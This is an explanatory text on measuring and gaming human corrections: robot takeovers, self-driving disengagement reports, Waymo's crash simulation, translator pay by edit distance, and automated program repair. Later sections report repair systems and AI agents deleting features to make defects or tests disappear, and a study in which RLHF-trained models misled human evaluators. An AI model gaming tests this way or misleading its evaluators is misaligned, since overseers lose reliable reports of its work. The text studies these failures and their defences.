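Operators also differ in how long they wait before intervening. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. They were 11 novices, 11 people with some relevant knowledge and five experienced operators. Each person could intervene once per mission by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers had recorded the robot's run in advance, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened.

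Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping near a wall, while experienced operators gave it time to free itself. The same robot would therefore score worse on time until first takeover if novices supervised it.

Jiang and colleagues then ran the simulation forward, with and without each person's help, to see how much of the tunnel the robot would explore. Help from the experienced and intermediate groups significantly increased the area explored, but help from novices made no significant difference. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. Novices were nonetheless as confident as the experienced operators, with average ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, respectively.

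These results are tentative because they come from only five experienced operators. The statistical analysis also seems to treat each operator's four missions as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. The forward simulation is still a useful addition because it measures what the takeover achieved, which can't be worked out from the takeover's timing or the distance to the new point.

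### What disengagement counts leave out

The best-known process measure for self-driving cars is the number of disengagements. California's former rules required companies to report each time a test car left autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because the test driver had to take control immediately for safety.

A low count of takeovers may mean that the car drives well, that its test driver is patient or that the roads are easy. California's Department of Motor Vehicles warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. They covered more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025 but excluded driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to charge passengers.

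The count also gives every disengagement the same weight. Taking over because the car is hesitating at a junction adds as much to the total as taking over to prevent a fatal crash. Many of the reported events had little to do with safety. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* gives overreporting of routine deactivations as a reason for replacing the reports.

Regulations adopted on 28 April 2026 ended the requirement. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, describes what companies must report instead. Some provisions applied immediately, and the DMV is phasing in others.

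| Report | What it covers |
|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it |
| Hard braking (testing only) | On roads with a limit of at least 35 mph, a car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by 3 m/s or more |
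| Crashes | Crashes under any type of permit, in the federal format |
| Distance | Total miles driven |

The reports on immobilisations give a better indication of severity than a disengagement count does, because they must include how many minutes the car stood still, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether it stopped on railway tracks.

The other new categories need more interpretation. Hard braking may be the right response to a child running into the road. If a car makes a bad decision without malfunctioning, a takeover might not count as a response to a system failure, depending on how companies read the definition.

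### Simulating the missing outcome

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has used a more direct method. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the company simulates what would have happened if the test driver had not taken over:

1. Start from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. Run the driving software on the recorded sensor data to predict the car's path over the next few seconds.
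2. Check whether this path overlaps with the recorded positions of other road users.
3. If it does, replace their recorded movements with a model of how they would have reacted to the car, for instance by braking or swerving after a short delay.
4. If the simulation still ends in contact, estimate the risk of injury from the object involved, the impact speed and the angle.

The third step is necessary because other people react to what the car does. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the test driver takes over and keeps up the speed. In the recording, the car behind has no reason to brake. If the simulation replayed that car's movements unchanged, the car might run into the slowing Waymo car, although a real driver would probably have braked.

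Schwall and colleagues applied the method to 6.1 million miles with test drivers around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, and to 65,000 driverless miles, some of them in 2020. Their injury scale runs from S0, where they expect no injury, to S3, where critical injuries are possible. S1 means at least a 10% chance of a minor or worse injury.

| Severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
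| S0 | 14 | 16 |
| S1, no airbag released | 1 | 8 |
| S1, airbag released in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| S2 or S3 | 0 | 0 |

More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in the simulation, so a raw count would consist almost entirely of events that would not have ended in a collision. Since 29 led to contact, there must have been over 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. The total includes routine disengagements because Waymo's definition was broader than California's.

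The simulated contacts also differed greatly in severity. In one, a driver cut in and braked sharply, and the Waymo car touched the other vehicle at a relative speed of 1 mph. In another, a car travelling the wrong way hit the stationary Waymo car at 29 mph. Each adds one to a disengagement count. The distance between the simulated path and the test driver's actual path wouldn't reliably show which contact was more serious either, because a small turn of the wheel can prevent a serious crash.

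The simulation estimates severity more directly than a count or a distance does, because it removes the correction and rates the harm that would have followed. Waymo needs the simulation because it can't let a car crash to find out whether a takeover was necessary, whereas Thellmann and colleagues could observe what uncorrected translation errors led to.

The table also includes errors that test drivers failed to correct, if these ended in contact. In two of the actual collisions, the driver had taken over, but too late to prevent contact. In simulation, the impact was moderately worse without the takeover, so Schwall and colleagues counted these two as simulated contacts and used the higher severity. An uncorrected error that caused a near miss doesn't appear in the table.

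### What the simulation assumes

The results depend heavily on how other people would have reacted. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls understanding those reactions correctly critical to knowing whether a collision would have happened. In the wrong-way case, Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. An alert driver might have swerved and avoided contact.

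Waymo based its models on data from real collisions and near-collisions, but for these results each model produced only one reaction to a given situation. Suppose that nine drivers in ten would brake in time and the tenth would hit the car. A model of a typical driver produces no contact, so the severity appears to be zero. The expected harm is actually a tenth of the harm of that collision. A better estimate would run many possible reactions and average the results:

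severity = sum over all outcomes of (probability without the takeover × harm)

Schwall and colleagues mention such probabilistic methods but chose the simpler one for transparency.

The simulated car also has to behave like the real one. Waymo checks this on closed courses, for example by comparing simulated braking with actual braking. For the 2019 disengagements, the researchers used the software version that was running at the time, so the results describe Waymo's cars as they were in 2019. A newer version might have avoided some of the contacts, but partly because engineers had already learned from those same events.

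A simulated collision can be severe even if the software made no serious mistake. In nearly all of the 47 contacts, another road user had broken a traffic rule or made some other error. The grade reflects what the takeover prevented. Deciding how much the car was at fault requires a separate judgement about what a good driver would have done.

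## What happens when the measure becomes a target

In most of the experiments described so far, nobody gained from a high or low score. In commercial work, however, a translator's pay can depend on edit distance or editing time, and developers use similar scores to choose between program repairs or to train language models. In these cases, it may be easier to improve the score than the output.

### Annotators who keep the count low

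Snover and colleagues expected some gaming when they introduced HTER. They divided by the length of the references because "crafty annotators" might otherwise favour long corrections.

Padding a correction with new words wouldn't lower the score, because each added word is also an edit. Adding k words to a correction with e edits and n words changes the score from e/n to (e + k)/(n + k), which is higher whenever e is smaller than n. A longer correction lowers the score only if the annotator leaves wordy passages alone. Suppose a 22-word output contains three wrong words and two superfluous ones. A full correction takes 5 edits and leaves 20 words, so HTER is 25%. An annotator who keeps the superfluous words makes 3 edits in a 22-word text, which gives 14%. If the references have 20 words, dividing by their length, as Snover's rule does, raises that to only 15%. Most of the reduction comes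 from skipping two edits, which a fixed length doesn't prevent.

Snover and colleagues thought that without coaching to keep the edit count low, annotators would take the easiest route, such as copying one of the reference translations, and HTER would be much too high. The coached annotators corrected slightly too little instead. The people who checked their work hadn't seen the machine's output, so they couldn't know which wording would save an edit. This is a good defence against undercorrection, but it requires two people to work on every sentence.

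### Paying translators by the word, the edit or the hour

Translation companies commonly pay post-editors in one of three ways. A per-word rate, usually 25–40% below the normal translation rate, rewards fast work. Payment by edit distance rewards changing more of the text, and an hourly rate rewards taking longer.

For *In search of a fair MTPE pricing model*, Sakamoto and Bawa Mason (2024) held a group discussion with managers from eight translation companies. The six companies that had answered a questionnaire beforehand all paid by the word; three also used hourly rates, and three also used edit distance. One manager thought that dishonest translators might over-edit to reach the right numbers, and that translators paid for speed stop researching unfamiliar terms. The managers found hourly rates the least useful because clients want to know the price in advance.

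The industry association GALA's *Guidelines for Dealing with Compensation Models* also warn that paying only by edit distance gives post-editors a conflict of interest, because they earn more by changing more but are supposed to leave good passages alone. ITI's *The use of machine translation in human translation workflows* recommends against using edit distance as the only basis for rates. The American Translators Association article *rethinking payments* nonetheless describes it as probably the most transparent option. Transparent here means that translator and client can both calculate it from the same two texts.

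To teach translation students about these schemes, Girletti and Lefer (2024) worked out what the same job would pay under each (*Introducing MTPE Pricing in Translator Training*). Twenty students corrected a 196-word product description.

| Basis of pay | Rate | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | €0.08 per word | €15.68 | €15.68 | €15.68 |
| Time | €0.50 per minute | €2.00 | €8.63 | €32.50 |
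| TER | €0.01 to €0.10 per word, depending on the share of text changed | €7.84 | €8.62 | €15.68 |

The TER rate was €0.04 per word for changing 1–25% of the text and €0.08 for changing 26–74%. Going from 25% to 26% takes about two more edits and doubles the pay from €7.84 to €15.68. Two of the students crossed that threshold. Nobody paid them, so they had no reason to aim for the higher rate, but a professional who had changed 24% of the text would. Charging for time in blocks of 15 minutes creates a similar jump between the 15th and 16th minute. A smooth rate would remove these jumps, but not the incentive to edit more or work more slowly. The students noticed both incentives.

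Software that records the work can also penalise careful people. The program in this exercise did not record the time students spent reading sentences they left unchanged. At the company studied in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023), the software deleted any period of more than two minutes without activity, including time spent on research. An hourly rate based on such a log would pay for typing but not for looking something up.

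Even if nobody games the score, edit distance is a poor estimate of the work. Terribile analysed 90 million words translated or post-edited by 879 linguists and found no strong correlation between edit distance and speed. In *A fuzzier approach to machine translation evaluation*, Parra Escartín and Arcedillo (2015) had two translators post-edit the same text. Their TER scores were similar, at 18.9 and 21.0, but one worked at 910 words per hour and the other at 1,728. The faster translator, who had experience of post-editing and knew the client's texts, would have earned about twice as much per hour if both were paid the same per edit.

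A company can instead set its rates from the average correction time, as Translated's *fair rate policy* describes. In the company's example, better machine translation raises a translator's speed from 600 to 900 words an hour. Her hourly earnings rise from €24 to €30, but her pay per word falls from 4 cents to 3.3. Translators paid this way can earn more today by hurrying, but if they all hurry, they may lower their future rates. They also have a reason to work slowly whenever the company collects data for a new rate.

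It is harder to say how much these incentives change what translators do, because the managers gave opinions and the students only calculated what they would have earned. Some over-editing happens anyway. Koponen and Salmi found that 34% of the edits made by five student post-editors were unnecessary, and *Investigating post-editing* (Stasimioti and Sosoni, 2021) reports that experienced translators tended to overcorrect. Unnecessary edits therefore don't prove that somebody is gaming the score. A proper test of the incentives would be to pay comparable translators in different ways for correcting the same texts.

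### Patches that delete the problem

The evidence is much stronger for software that repairs programs. GenProg, an early repair system, searched for changes to a faulty program that would make it pass all its tests. Its developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems.

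| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects reportedly repaired | 55 of 105 | 24 of 24 | 54 of 105 |
| Defects with a patch that gives the right output in the tests | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Defects correctly repaired | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Patches with the right test output that amount to one deletion | 104 of 110 | 37 of 44 | 22 of 27 |

The drop from the first row to the second came from errors in the test scripts, some of which checked only whether the program had ended normally, without looking at its output. The drop from the second row to the third came from gaps in the tests. If no test uses a function properly, a repair system can remove the function and pass. Some patches removed important checks and created new security holes of the same kind as Apple's skipped signature check.

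Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality. It deleted lines or blocks of code, forced a condition to be always true or always false, or made a function return early. Kali found patches that produced the right test output for 27 defects and correct patches for three, on both counts at least as many as any of the three more elaborate systems.

Stronger tests stopped the false repairs. When Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again on these defects, it produced no patches. The tests didn't help it find real repairs, possibly because its search didn't include any.

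Earlier researchers had asked why GenProg's patches were so much simpler than programmers' patches for the same defects. Qi and colleagues answered that the simple patches didn't work. Anyone who judged the severity of the defects by the size of GenProg's patches would have greatly underestimated it.

Banning deletions would go too far, because some bugs consist of code that shouldn't be there. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) describes a Kali patch for the programming language PHP that had the same effect as the developers' fix, which removed an entire `if` statement.

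### AI agents that delete the feature

AI agents still sometimes remove a defect by deleting the code around it. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to open-source projects. Each pull request added a small feature. Most of the defects broke a project rule, such as which part of the code may depend on which. Three Claude models reviewed each pull request five times, with instructions to fix any problems and keep the change minimal.

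| Model working alone | Runs in which the defect was gone | Runs in which it was gone and the added files remained | Runs that removed the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 28% | 13 of 125 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 72% | 47% | 31 of 125 |
| Fable 5.1 | 80% | 45% | 44 of 125 |

The largest model, Fable, was clearly the best in the first column but no better than Sonnet in the second, because it had deleted the feature in over a third of its runs. Deletion was unusually easy in these runs because the defect was often in a file that the pull request had just added.

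Wynter also gave the agents findings from a commercial checker, which stated where each rule violation was and what the repair should achieve. If an agent deleted a file that the pull request had added, the checker reported the deletion as another problem. The agent then had one more attempt, in which it could restore the file and repair the code instead. To measure the effect of this deletion check, Wynter repeated the experiment without it, changing nothing else.

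| Model with the checker's findings | Feature removed, check off | Feature removed, check on | Working repairs, check off | Working repairs, check on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 19 of 125 | 7 of 125 | 54% | 69% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 29 of 125 | 2 of 125 | 70% | 90% |
| Fable 5.1 | 17 of 125 | 0 of 125 | 85% | 93% |

A repair counts as working here if the code also compiles and keeps its feature. The check raised the cost per change by 13–42%, mainly because more runs needed a second attempt. Fable's gain in working repairs could be due to chance, since some of the rewritten code didn't compile.

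The check also misses some deleted code because it looks for missing files. It did not flag a file that an agent had emptied but not deleted. Across all versions of the experiment, 21 Python repairs kept the file but deleted the function that the pull request had added. Wynter found these only by inspecting the changes afterwards. Wynter's company sells the checker, and the team that built it also built the separate scoring program.

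The agents had the opposite problem when there was nothing to fix. Working alone on five correct pull requests, Haiku edited the code in 64% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Fable edited it in 80% of runs and deleted the feature in the other 20%. The agents may have taken the instruction to fix any problems to mean that there were some.

### Rewarding small corrections

Developers could discourage such rewriting by rewarding small edits, but they would also need a separate test of correctness. Shirafuji and colleagues included a "model" in their comparison that returned every faulty program unchanged. It repaired nothing, yet its edit distance was 0 and its BLEU score for similarity to the correct program was 90.8, higher than the 88.7 of a neural network they had trained to repair programs.

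Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined the two in *QiMeng-PRepair*. They first trained language models with a reward only for correct repairs. The models repaired more programs as training went on, but they also rewrote more of the code. The edit cost, the number of line edits divided by the number of lines in the faulty program, eventually rose above 0.6.

To measure how precise the repairs were, Ke and colleagues counted a repair as a success only if it passed all the tests and

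edit cost of the repair / edit cost of the reference fix ≤ p

With p = 1, the repair may take no more edits than the reference fix, and with p = 2 it may take up to twice as many. If c of n generated repairs succeed, the score is

fix_p@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k repairs chosen at random all fail, so the score is the chance that at least one succeeds. If 4 of 10 repairs succeed, for example, fix_p@2 is 1 − 15/45, or 67%. For k = 1, the score is simply c/n.

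For training, they used a reward that doesn't need a reference fix:

- 0 if the repair is incorrect
- 1 − β × penalty if it is correct

The penalty lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how the number of edits in the repair compares with the number in the model's other correct repairs of the same program. β sets the penalty's weight. With β = 0.5, a correct repair of average size earns 0.75, and one that is a standard deviation larger earns 0.63. The penalty applies only when a large enough share of the model's attempts at that program are correct. Otherwise, every correct repair earns 1. An unchanged program still fails its tests, so it earns nothing.

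The table shows the results for the larger of the two trained models, in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing chips. "Precise" means fix_p@1 with p = 1.

| Reward in training | Python: correct | Python: precise | Verilog: correct | Verilog: precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Correctness and small edits | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

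With the correctness-only reward, the model solved more Verilog problems than before, but only 8.5% of its attempts were precise repairs. Adding the edit penalty raised that share to 68.1% without reducing the number of correct repairs. For the smaller model in Python, the penalty reduced correct repairs from 80.5% to 79.1%.

These evaluations suit the method because people or language models planted the bugs in working programs, so a small fix always existed. But if a programmer has misunderstood the task, the best repair may be a complete rewrite. The penalty also makes good tests more important, because if deleting one line is enough to pass them and a real repair takes five edits, the deletion earns the higher reward.

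### Learning from users' corrections

Language models can also learn from the changes that users make to their drafts. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) introduce PRELUDE, a framework that aims to minimize the total edit distance between the drafts and the user's final versions. After a substantial edit, their method asks a language model which preference would explain the change, such as a liking for bullet points. It then adds that preference to the prompt when a similar document comes up, without retraining the model.

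Learning the user's preferences reduced the total edit distance over 200 drafts by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. However, the user was GPT-4, which made no edits if a draft had the style that the researchers had assigned to that kind of document. A summary with a serious factual error could therefore have an edit distance of zero if it was in the right style. In a small test with three people, the total edit distance was 211 for drafts written with the learned preferences and 98 for drafts written with the true preferences. These results show that the method learned preferences, but they don't measure errors.

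*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026), which builds on PRELUDE, describes three ways to train a model on the same drafts and edits. The model can imitate the edited versions, learn to prefer each edited version to its draft, or learn to avoid drafts with a high edit distance.

Of the three methods, only the preference method doesn't reward an error that the user overlooks. It learns nothing from the error, because the draft and the final version are identical. Imitation treats the faulty draft as an example to follow, and the method based on edit distance gives it a perfect score.

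Misra and colleagues found that combining the methods worked better than any one alone in writing tasks with simulated users. One combination trains several versions of the model and increasingly uses whichever one users edit least. With real users, this could favour versions whose errors are hard to see. Suppose that two versions each make an error in 10% of drafts and that every correction takes the same amount of editing. If users notice all of the first version's errors but only half of the second's, they edit the second half as much. The method would then increasingly use the second version, even though 5% of its users' final texts contain an error.

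Training on human approval has had this kind of effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge answers that a model produced before and after such training. People accepted wrong answers from the trained model more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for programming tasks. The model had become more convincing without becoming better at the tasks, though nobody had told it to mislead. Some of its faulty programs passed all the tests that the evaluators had written. The model was rewarded for approval rather than low edit distance, so the effect might differ in size when training on edits. But a reader who wrongly accepts an answer would normally not edit it either.

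Developers can penalise a robot each time a person intervenes. In *RLIF* (2023), Luo, Dong and colleagues gave a robot a reward of −1 when a person took over and 0 otherwise. Robots trained this way learned better than those trained to imitate the person's corrections, especially when the corrections were poor, as they often are. However, the penalty, like a count of interventions, is the same however severe the mistake. The experiments tested how well the robots learned their tasks, so they leave open how often a robot would learn to make mistakes too quickly for anyone to stop it.

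### Exploits and defences

An uncorrected error improves both the distance score and the effort score, whether somebody hid it, ignored it or, like Lijo's over-trusting reviewer, never checked. Other ways of gaming the scores affect the two differently.

| Exploit | Outcome measure | Process measure | Defence | Main cost of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding errors or leaving them in | Falls | Falls | Blind audits with planted errors | Preparing and removing the errors |
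| Over-editing | Rises | Usually rises | An independent corrector | Paying for a second correction |
| Choosing a convenient target | Usually falls | Usually falls | Tests, or a checker who can't see the original | Writing tests, which still have gaps |
| Working slowly or hastily | Changes little if the final text is the same | Rises or falls | Timing several people on the same output | Duplicate work or surveillance |
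| Leaving rework to someone else | Falls | Falls for the first corrector | Delayed follow-up | Waiting, and tracing each repair to its cause |

Audits without planted errors do little to deter post-editors from skipping checks. Suppose a post-editor saves 10 minutes per draft by not checking it. If 10% of drafts contain an error, and auditors review 5% of drafts and find half the errors in them, the chance of discovery is 0.25% per draft. Getting caught would have to cost the post-editor 4,000 minutes of pay, or about 67 hours, before checking became worthwhile. If the company instead plants a known error in 5% of drafts, the chance of discovery rises to 5%, and a penalty of 200 minutes of pay is enough.

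But careful people miss planted errors too. Without highlights, the translators in the study by Sarti and colleagues left 56% of them uncorrected. If misses are independent, an average translator would miss five in a row about 5.5% of the time. So a company would need to plant at least five or six errors per person to distinguish someone who doesn't check from an average translator, and make sure that none of the errors reached a client.

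The company could check for over-editing by paying one translator by edit distance and having another, paid by the hour, independently correct a sample of the same texts. Because their incentives differ, a large difference in edit distance would be a reason to look more closely, but it wouldn't prove over-editing. The translator who changed more may also have found more errors, as the NLP experts did when they corrected abstracts in their own field, so somebody would still have to judge the edits one by one.

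Slow and hasty work are harder to detect, because a text doesn't show whether its editor spent ten minutes thinking or taking a break. Software that monitors translators continuously would help, but one of the managers in Sakamoto and Bawa Mason's discussion called it "scary". Another thought that translators would accept it for 25% more pay. Even with monitoring, haste can't easily be detected, since a fast translator may just be good.

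A corrector who leaves work for the next person lowers their own edit distance and time but may raise the total. At the company that Terribile studied, a second linguist revised every text, so a manager could add the reviser's time and edits to the first translator's. In software, the extra work may come months later, and a follow-up, like a revert rate, counts only the faults that somebody finds. A follow-up also delays any payment that depends on the result. One translation company in the group discussion already had to make its translators wait for their money until a client had calculated the edit distance, and counting later repairs would make them wait longer.
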